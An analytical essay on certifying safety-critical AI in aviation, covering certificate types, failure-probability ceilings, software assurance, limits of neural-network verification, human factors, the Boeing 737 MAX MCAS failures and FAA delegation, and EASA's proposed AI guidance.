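# Organisational and human factors in certifying safety-critical AI systems

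## What certification examines and what it takes for granted

Certification is formal recognition by a public authority or accredited body that a product, service, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Governments demand it, or something close to it, for aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and cars, where a failure can kill. Artificial intelligence is now entering these fields as software that reads scans, steers vehicles or suggests a landing order to air traffic controllers. Authorities approve such software mainly on evidence about the software itself, namely how accurate it is, how well it copes with unusual inputs and how hard it is to attack.

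But a doctor also reads the scan, a driver sits behind the wheel, and companies decide how much training each of them gets. How far does the approval of a safety-critical AI system also cover the people who use it and the organisations that build, approve and run it? Aviation is a good place to start because its law specifies who must approve what.

### One aircraft and its approvals

*Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the European Union's basic law on civil aviation safety, defines certification as recognising, after an appropriate assessment, that a person, company, product or piece of equipment complies with the rules, and issuing a certificate to attest it. A declaration is weaker because the company vouches for its own compliance. Oversight is the continuing check that a certificate holder still complies.

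Before granting recognition, an authority can examine a product, the process used to develop it, an organisation, or a person. The Airbus A350-900, a long-haul airliner, shows how these examinations are divided.

In 2007 Airbus applied for a type certificate for the A350, the design approval that every new type of aircraft needs before delivery to an airline. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued it on 30 September 2014. According to EASA (2014), 40 engineers and test pilots sat on 16 technical panels, and the agency's flight test teams took part in more than 250 hours of flying. Its staff and national experts logged over 60,000 hours of work and reviewed and accepted nearly 700 documents. All this work went into approving the design, and each A350 then needs its own certificate of airworthiness, which attests that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition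 to fly safely.

Airbus also needs approval as a design company. According to EASA's *Design Organisations Approvals*, the holder of such an approval may carry out design work within a stated scope, and the agency may accept its compliance documents without further verification. European law also allows an approved company with the necessary privilege to issue some certificates for its own designs. When an authority trusts a company's engineers to check their own work, it moves part of its examination from the aircraft to the company, so the product's approval depends partly on the organisation's.

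An airline that wants to carry passengers in the A350 needs a separate operating certificate, for which it must satisfy an authority about its crews, training, procedures and maintenance arrangements. The general principle, as the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) puts it, is that organisations may operate once they have proved that they will discharge their duties safely. (The association is the trade body of American aerospace manufacturers.)

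Finally, the pilot must hold a licence, a medical certificate and a type rating, which is the qualification to fly that type of aircraft. The product approval partly covers pilot training, because under European law a type certificate includes "operational suitability data", among them the minimum syllabus for training pilots on the type. EASA's *CS-FCD Issue 2* (2021) contains the specifications for deciding whether an aircraft counts as a new type or a variant of an existing one, and for the training, checks and recent experience its pilots need. The decision matters commercially as well as for safety, because an airline may need to do much less retraining for a variant.

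The development process has no certificate of its own in this arrangement. Authorities examine it inside the product approval, by means of assurance levels.

### Severity, probability and the crew

Technical safety evidence starts from what could go wrong. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for large aircraft, describes one method the agency accepts for showing that a design meets a requirement (a "means of compliance"). The manufacturer considers what would happen if the aircraft lost each of a system's functions, or if the function worked wrongly. Each such outcome is a failure condition, and its effects determine how rare it must be. EASA's categories match the FAA's.

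| Failure condition | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on flight crew | Ceiling per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; some discomfort | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins; distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or less efficient work | 1 in 100,000 |
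| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Distress or so much work that nobody can rely on the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers show that a design stays under the ceiling by working down from the outcome to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and up from each component's failure to its effects. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is under the ceiling. A shared power supply or a design mistake common to both channels would make that calculation invalid, because the channels would no longer be independent, so the manufacturer has to look for such common causes separately. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated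 probability.

The figure of one in a billion has a rather homely origin. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left one in 10 million for all system failures together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

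10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours, so a condition exactly at the limit has about a 6 per cent chance of ever occurring in that fleet. The FAA has kept the limit because service experience with it has been acceptable, but warns that it is not a goal for the accident rate. It could hardly serve as one, because the calculation behind it never included the other nine-tenths of accidents.

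The table covers how a failure can overload, injure or kill the crew, but it gives no rate for the crew's own errors. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to estimate crew error numerically, and asks for a judgement instead. The manufacturer must verify that a warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Pilots and human factors specialists contribute to that judgement, sometimes with simulator trials, and the manufacturer must consider what happens if the crew makes a mistake. But if the cues are judged recognisable and the workload tolerable, the manufacturer may assume in the analysis that the crew will respond correctly. Otherwise it must change the task or the system.

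The safety analysis treats the crew's response as a yes-or-no question, while the rest of the calculation runs to nine decimal places. Suppose that a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and passes because a prompt response by the crew keeps its effects within the "major" class. Now suppose that one crew in a thousand responds wrongly and loses the aircraft. The loss would occur once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the ceiling for a catastrophic condition, but the analysis would not include it. The FAA's caution is still defensible, since an invented error rate would make the result look more precise than it was. The next section discusses the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which showed how serious the consequences of such an assumption about pilots can be.

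The FAA also requires the evidence to show that a catastrophic condition will not occur if the factory builds the aircraft to the approved design, and the airline flies it and mechanics maintain it by approved procedures. The other certificates cover whether they do so.

### Assurance levels and security

Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break, but software fails because somebody specified, designed or wrote it wrongly, and engineers cannot test every state of a complex system to find the mistake. The accepted substitute for these probabilities is development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors. The assurance level sets how rigorous that work must be, with more rigour required where a malfunction would do more harm.

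DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels. Level A applies where the software could cause a catastrophe, level D where it could cause only a minor failure condition, and level E is the lowest. Zietsman (2026) writes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that level A requires engineers to trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to source code and tests. They must also be able to trace each piece of code back to the requirement that called for it. Code without such a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly.

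The assurance level indicates how carefully people worked but gives no failure rate for the resulting system. Certification here examines the process, and it covers the engineers only through the documents and test records they wrote, not the deadline they worked under.

Security needs its own assessment because the FAA's safety method excludes sabotage and similar deliberate acts from the external events it considers. EASA introduced formal cybersecurity rules for aircraft certification in 2020. Engineers identify the threats to a system and assign security assurance levels, with the highest levels for the threats with the worst consequences. European rules also require design companies, airports, airlines and training organisations to protect their activities against attacks that could affect safety.

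AI brings threats that were not anticipated when these standards were written. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. In model bypassing, the attacker creates conditions in which the model is never used. A February 2024 review by the Aerospace Industries Association found no guidance on defending against either, and no security standard for ground-based air traffic control software.

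### When behaviour comes from data

A machine learning system fits this scheme poorly at the step where requirements become code. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually build a neural network. They collect examples, split them into training, validation and test sets, and choose a structure for the network. A training program then repeatedly feeds the training examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce it. Development ends when the network scores well enough on the test set, which was not used in training.

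An engineer can write a requirement that a neural network find a runway in a camera image, but no line of code carries it out. The ability lies in the network's weights, perhaps millions of them, and nobody can identify the ones that correspond to "runway in light rain", so the upward and downward links of DO-178C cannot be made. Zietsman quotes a report for EASA: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." He adds that a model may give different outputs for the same input. That is true of systems that sample their answers, such as chatbots, but it is a lesser concern for the kind of network that Bello and colleagues discuss, whose developers freeze it before approval and have to reopen the whole qualification if they change it. A frozen network can give the same output every time for the same input, but its requirements still cannot be traced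 to particular weights.

Test scores are not enough to show that a neural network meets a target of one failure in a billion flight hours. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it errs on fewer than about 3 images in 10,000. That rate is still far from the target, even allowing for the difference between images and flight hours. Engineers can surround the network with monitors and backups, as they do with any unreliable part. But a second network trained on the same images is a poor backup because it will probably fail on the same images as the first, so engineers can't calculate the chance of both failing by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

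Much of the scrutiny then has to move from the code to the data. Developers define the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, and have to show that the training examples represent those conditions. Existing standards give little help with this. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) cites a review that found problems with traceability, the different life cycle of machine learning, and the lack of methods for verifying datasets. EASA is writing its own AI objectives, which a later section describes. In aviation the problem still lies mostly in the future, since Stroeve and colleagues place AI for cockpits and control rooms at the research and development stage.

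Certification also faces a less mathematical problem, which is that companies want to give AI some tasks that certified software has never done, because a trained and licensed human did them. The Aerospace Industries Association mentions this in passing, but it deserves more weight. When a machine takes over such a task, the pilot's or mechanic's licence no longer provides assurance that the task will be done competently. The product approval has to provide that assurance, and there may be no standard for it. The remaining human has a different job, usually watching the machine, which the old licence did not necessarily test for.

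### Terms for people and organisations

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with technology, and the use of that study in design. A human factors specialist might ask which of three simultaneous alarms a tired pilot will look at first. Two problems recur wherever machines do the routine work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. For example, a controller might adopt a suggested landing order without noticing that it puts a light aircraft close behind a heavy one. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine usually does it. A pilot who has let the autopilot fly nearly every approach for years may handle the aircraft clumsily when the autopilot disconnects.

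The two can compound each other, since a person who has lost the skill is less able to notice that the machine is wrong. Neither is a machine fault in the severity table's sense, and the software may meet its specification throughout.

Organisational factors are features of a company or authority that affect safety, such as staffing, incentives, training, reporting and lines of authority. For example, paying airline managers a bonus for punctuality affects safety, even if the airline does not intend it to. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety in practice. An example is a mechanic reporting that he left a spanner behind because he expects to be thanked rather than punished.

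A safety management system (SMS) is the formal counterpart to safety culture. It consists of an organisation's processes for finding hazards, controlling risk, monitoring results and assigning responsibility. An airline with a working SMS might notice from flight data that hurried approaches cluster at one airport, change the procedure there, and assign a named manager to check whether the number falls. Regulators have been requiring more organisations to have an SMS. In April 2024 the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to commuter and on-demand operators and to companies that sell air tours. An inspector can examine an SMS far more easily than a culture, but a company may have a complete, well-organised SMS even though its staff don't report hazards.

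### Two opening answers

One view is that product approval should be narrow because other approvals cover people and organisations. The Aerospace Industries Association describes this arrangement without arguing for it, but it can be defended. A manufacturer sells the same aircraft to many airlines and cannot control whom they hire or how long their crews have been awake. The authority that inspects an airline has some chance of controlling both. Separate certificates also make clear who is responsible for each duty, and they let an authority suspend one pilot or airline without grounding every aircraft of the type. A single approval would require the same examiners to judge flight controls, rosters and morale, and a good design could lose its approval because one airline was careless.

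The approvals are also linked. The minimum training syllabus accompanies the type certificate, and EASA explains that the crew data it approves with a design are used in the pilot's type rating. The FAA wants the flight manual to contain every crew action on which the safety analysis relies. If a hazard is missed despite these links, a defender of the arrangement will say that somebody did one of the approvals badly and should do it better.

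The rival answer is that safety belongs to the whole sociotechnical system, meaning people, procedures, organisations and equipment working together. Stroeve and colleagues hold that safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI system, because the effect of an AI component depends on how it interacts with other equipment, with people following procedures, and with the circumstances at the time. On that view, separate approvals can each be sound and still miss a hazard that arises from these interactions.

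In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer shows in a simulator that pilots notice when its AI adviser gives a bad recommendation. The airline trains its crews to the approved minimum, and every pilot passes the test. Two years later, the adviser has been right several thousand times in a row, the airline has cut back its refresher courses within the rules, and a crew at the end of a night flight accepts a bad recommendation. Each certificate was correct when it was issued, but nobody was responsible for examining how the adviser, the training and the working conditions would combine.

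The FAA has already encountered a similar problem between systems within an aircraft. When the FAA revised its safety assessment rules in August 2024, *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explained that aircraft systems had become far more integrated since 1970, and that consistent criteria would reduce the chance of a hazard falling into a gap between the requirements for different systems. If requirements for engines and flight controls can leave such a gap, requirements for machines and for their users presumably can too. But that is an analogy, and the direct evidence is more limited. Stroeve and colleagues propose their own assessment method, illustrate it with one research prototype for air traffic control, and describe the resulting insights as qualitative.

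The disagreement is largely about the assumptions that one approval passes to the next, such as a pilot's reaction time or the adequacy of a minimum course. Dividing certification among separate approvals may be enough if someone checks that these assumptions hold in service and has the power to act when they do not. Aviation also suits this arrangement best because the other approvals exist there, whereas a driver needs no type rating to switch on the automation in a new car.

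## The Boeing 737 MAX and what its certification assumed about pilots and the manufacturer

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one into the Java Sea in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional software with rules written by engineers, not an AI system trained on data. The case matters here because the FAA's approval of the aircraft depended on assumptions about pilots and Boeing that turned out to be wrong.

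### How MCAS came to depend on one sensor

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. The MAX is the fourth generation, and its engines have larger fans and reshaped housings. Early in the design work, Boeing found that the engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

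The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. The software operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down, and when the angle fell again it moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

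With a healthy sensor this cycle ends by itself, because lowering the nose reduces the angle. A sensor stuck at a high value gives the same reading however far the nose drops, so the cycle can continue until the aircraft hits the ground. The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them. The first three safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) summary of its return-to-service review were the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement MCAS could command.

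MCAS began as a milder function for high speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing left its hazard classification unchanged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that the safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to revise the assessment. The team found no documented safety analysis of the later revisions.

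The sensor was overlooked partly because of the rules for modifying an existing type. A manufacturer has to examine whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors affected MCAS, but Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not cover them. Boeing's analysis of combined failures also considered only the worst case for these sensors, in which one is lost and the other is wrong. That case already counted as catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and nobody reconsidered the lesser failure of one wrong sensor, which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

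### Four seconds

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. That class allows a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing justified it with four assumptions about the crew:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
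- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

The relevant memorised procedure was for a "runaway" stabiliser. The pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot, cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches and turn a trim wheel by hand. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB noted that they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

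The guidance also suggested how fast pilots react. It told test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, often for one second to represent recognition and three more to represent reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this instruction for test flights into a design assumption about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in the time allowed it would move

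0.27 × (1 + 3) = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot should be able to overcome. On the accident flights the first MCAS movements lasted ten seconds and nine seconds, enough for about two and a half degrees.

The review team looked for studies supporting the assumed four-second pilot response time and found none. The three-second reaction time goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Unlike test pilots, who know which fault is coming, airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect one. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer times even for events the pilots expected, and in FAA studies some pilots of small private aircraft took minutes to notice a malfunction. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

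Boeing put pilots in a simulator to check its classification. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and the pilots coped. But the engineers did not simulate the broken sensor that would cause the movement, so the pilots got none of the other warnings that such a sensor sets off. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the movement, whatever the cause. A human factors specialist might have objected, but nobody had marked MCAS as needing human factors scrutiny, and Boeing did not assess it against the flight-deck design rule 25.1302.

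### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays differed from the first officer's, and the crew asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it up again, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it back down. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

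These pilots did much of what Boeing had assumed, re-trimming after almost every activation, but they did not recognise a runaway stabiliser and cut its power. Boeing had expected *continuous* unwanted movement to trigger that recognition, whereas a stabiliser that stops whenever the pilot presses a switch doesn't look much like a runaway.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had survived the same fault. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew what to do. They used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim and flew on using the manual trim wheel. Afterwards the captain reported several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cutout switches, so the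 next crew did not learn that using them had worked.

On 7 November the FAA ordered a fuller version of the runaway procedure that described the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. Regulators in Ethiopia and elsewhere required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* explains.

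On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the reading from the right one. The stick shaker operated, the displays disagreed and MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. After a second activation the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This was the correct procedure, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase. The Joint Authorities Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator and noticed that it did not reproduce this resistance. About half a minute before impact the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had restored power to the electric trim.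 Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

Figures from the House committee's staff make it hard to call three of the four pilots unusually weak. The Lion Air captain and first officer had more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 and lacked the experience on the previous 737 model that Boeing had assumed MAX pilots would have.

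Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. In their final report, Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Ethiopian investigators, in a report issued in December 2022, named the repeated MCAS inputs caused by the false reading as the probable cause (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB objected that the crew could have recovered by responding appropriately under existing procedures, and France's accident investigators made similar criticisms (AVweb, *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*).

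The NTSB may well be right that a trained crew could have recovered that flight. This is compatible with its criticism of the certification three years earlier, because a certification authority needs to know not just whether crews can recover but how often they would, amid those alarms and without warning.

### How often may a crew fail?

The required success rate follows from the ceilings in the previous section. Take a fault that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a "major" condition, and suppose that the aircraft is lost whenever the crew fails to recover. To keep such losses below one in a billion hours, the crew's failure rate can be at most

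10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴,

or one failure in 10,000 attempts.

As with the error-free test images in the previous section, an unbroken run of successes shows only that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of successes. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 recoveries without a failure, each by a different crew, because a crew that has met the fault once is no longer surprised by it. If the evidence came from airline service, at one fault per 100,000 hours, 30,000 faults would take 3 billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to reach that total.

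A realistic study might use 50 crews. If all of them recovered, the study would support only the claim that the failure rate is no more than about 6 per cent, and that limit is 600 times too high.

The picture improves quickly if engineers make the fault rarer.

| Fault occurs once in | Crews may fail at most once in | Recoveries without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 10,000 | about 30,000 |
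| 1 million hours | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10 million hours | 100 | about 300 |
| 100 million hours | 10 | about 30 |

Nobody can test the assumption about pilots in the first row, though a single airline could test the one in the last row. This is a good reason to compare two sensors, or limit how far the software can move the stabiliser, before relying on the crew. Boeing's own instructions for safe design called for the same order, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had departed from them by making pilot action a main protection against MCAS hazards before trying to design them out.

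A small study can refute an assumption about pilots, even when confirming it would take a far larger one. If one crew in ten would fail, a study of 30 crews has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The true failure rate for MCAS is unknown, but of the three flights that the NTSB compared, two ended in a crash and the third had an extra pilot. At a rate of one failure in 10,000, two crashes would be expected only after some 20,000 activations, and the type had been in airline service for less than two years. Three flights are a tiny sample, and investigators studied them because of the crashes, but these limitations cannot explain so large a difference from one in 10,000. Testing a few dozen unprepared airline crews in a simulator, with the stick shaker active, would probably have revealed the problem.

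The limits of methods for assessing human error partly excuse Boeing. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to estimate the probability of human error for a particular design, and considered the qualitative methods unsatisfactory too. In 2019 the NTSB thought better methods had probably appeared since, and complained that certification still did not require them. It asked the FAA to develop validated tools for checking assumptions about pilots, and to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault might produce.

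Boeing classed one MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant its probability could not exceed one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system could meet the limit with a failure probability of one in 10,000. The review team believed that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

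### Approval by the manufacturer's own employees

An independent examiner might have caught these mistakes, but Boeing did much of the examining itself. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private persons. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme, a company runs a unit whose members determine, on the agency's behalf, whether the company's designs comply with the rules. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, 24 of them engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

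The FAA at first delegated about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans and handed over more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have improved the design. For instance, MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to alter how the control column felt to the pilot. If FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use, which would probably have covered the possibility that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots control with the column.

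PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarised the review as finding that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The review is more cautious. It found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but information about it reached disconnected groups in fragments, and nobody updated the certification plans when the function expanded to low speeds. The hazard assessments arrived too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind them stayed in Boeing's internal files. One omission was deliberate, though the review does not give a reason for it. During certification, somebody removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the function.

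The Democratic staff of the House committee went further in their September 2020 report, which followed an 18-month investigation and drew on some 600,000 pages of records. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions, a "culture of concealment" and conflicted representation among the report's main themes. Conflicted representatives are employees who are paid by Boeing but are supposed to act for the FAA. The staff also blamed the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". They rejected regulatory compliance as a defence, arguing that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulations are at fault. The report is partisan, but it agrees with the aviation authorities' review on the main technical points.

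The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. FAA supervisors had interviewed these employees and recorded a finding about it. Employees with doubts were expected to resolve them inside Boeing first. They could contact an FAA engineer to better understand an FAA method, but then had to submit a summary of the conversation. This makes it less likely that a worried engineer would have telephoned the FAA, though it does not prove that anyone suppressed a warning about MCAS.

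There are nevertheless serious arguments for delegation. Most aviation authorities use it, and the people who design a flight control system understand it better than a visiting official can. An authority that repeated all their work would need a publicly funded workforce about as large as the industry's own. The safety record under delegation had also been good, with one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years before the crashes. The review team accepted this and held that even extensive delegation does not in itself reduce safety, provided that the authority stays engaged. With two people per aircraft programme, the FAA could hardly stay engaged.

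### Judging the people who build the aircraft

The sociologist John Downer gave a deeper explanation of delegation in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), nearly a decade before the first crash. In one of his examples, engineers test a running jet engine by firing birds into it. The rules require the bird to hit the most vulnerable point at the most damaging speed, but experts disagree about where that point is and whether a faster bird does more harm or less. Even a simple test depends on judgements that no rulebook can settle, and an aircraft needs thousands of tests. The people best able to make these judgements are the manufacturer's employees who have worked on the system for years.

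The regulator cannot determine for itself whether the flight control system is safe, so it judges whether the engineers who vouch for it are competent and honest. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. Officials can learn who is diligent and who cuts corners from daily contact and professional gossip, without being able to design an aircraft themselves. The scale of delegation suggests that he was describing normal practice. In 1993 a congressional audit office estimated that designees did 90 to 95 per cent of certification work.

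The usual justification for this arrangement is that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as regulators do. Downer cites the DC-10, whose accidents in the 1970s and 1980s ruined its reputation and helped end its maker's independence. But he doubts that the two sides' interests fully align, because a company that stakes its future on a new model must also consider schedules and costs, and engineers are not the most impartial judges of their own designs.

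The MAX confirms the descriptive part of his argument. The FAA did rely on Boeing's people, and its 24 engineers could not have done otherwise. The case gives less support to the idea that judging people can replace judging machines. Much of what was wrong with MCAS could be understood without years of hands-on experience. A competent outsider with an accurate diagram could have seen that one sensor controlled a powerful surface and that the command would repeat. The FAA's main difficulty was that it never had this information in one place, and knowing better whom to trust would not have provided it.

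Boeing had split the safety analysis of MCAS among several documents, and nobody assessed it as a complete function. The House committee's staff concluded that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. An honest, competent engineer can still vouch for a system after seeing only part of it. The most important question was how surprised pilots behave. Aircraft engineers had no special expertise on this that would justify deferring to them, and the FAA had very few human factors specialists of its own.

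The form of delegation had also changed. Downer described a system in which the FAA chose individual designees, usually from the manufacturer's nominees, and trained them. Under the newer programme, the FAA authorised a unit within the company, and the company selected its members. Officials now judged the organisation that judged the engineers, and had less of the personal contact on which Downer's argument depends. A defender of Downer could fairly say that the FAA did second-order regulation badly in this case and should do it well, which would mean examining the company's pressures, staffing and lines of communication as seriously as its calculations. The need for this is greater with neural networks, because even their builders cannot interpret the weights.

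### The reforms and what came of them

After the accidents, Boeing revised MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading, and the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. By then the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had taken up a certification bill, which its *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020) presents as a response to the committee's investigation. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020.

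Several of the act's provisions correspond closely to the failures described above. The FAA must itself review and validate the underlying human factors assumptions before it delegates a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment for critical design features of large airliners. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can command the flight controls without the crew's input. The FAA now approves each new member of a company's delegated unit, and a supervisor who interferes with a member's work for the agency can face a civil penalty. The act also required manufacturers to have safety management systems, and the FAA's April 2024 rule on these systems covers companies that both design and build aircraft.

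Progress on the pilot assumptions has been slower. The FAA's 2024 guidance still lets a safety assessment assume that crews will respond correctly every time if the judgement about them is favourable. FAA validation of that judgement is an improvement on 2017, when the relevant officials had not seen the assumptions, but it does not supply the missing evidence from 30,000 crews.

Congress also compromised on cockpit alerts. The act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system that helps crews sort out several warnings at once. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them and in return required improvements across the MAX fleet, including an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick-shaker warning. The exemption keeps the versions alike,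 which spares pilots some confusion, but it leaves the older alerting design in service for decades.

The act's most direct examination of the organisation was by an expert panel on the safety culture of companies with delegated authority, which reported on Boeing in February 2024, more than five years after the first crash. The panel found a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety culture, and many employees could not explain the company's safety reporting arrangements. Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated engineers, which made retaliation against them harder, but the panel thought it could still happen, for example through decisions about pay. It also judged that Boeing gave human factors too little weight given their importance to safety. The panel had begun its work before January 2024, when a plug covering an unused door opening blew off an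 Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault, not a fault in the certified design.

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years. The agency had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

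## EASA's proposed rules for AI in aviation

After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress told the FAA to check what manufacturers assume about pilots. EASA is now working out what companies should have to show about the pilots, controllers and mechanics who will use AI. As of September 2026, it had published detailed guidance and proposals but had not turned them into binding rules.

### Law, proposals and guidance

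EASA sets out its proposals most fully in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on AI, a 283-page document from March 2024. It describes the paper's objectives as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. The objectives can still affect an individual project because EASA may refer to them in a certification review item, a formal record of how the agency and an applicant will settle a particular question.

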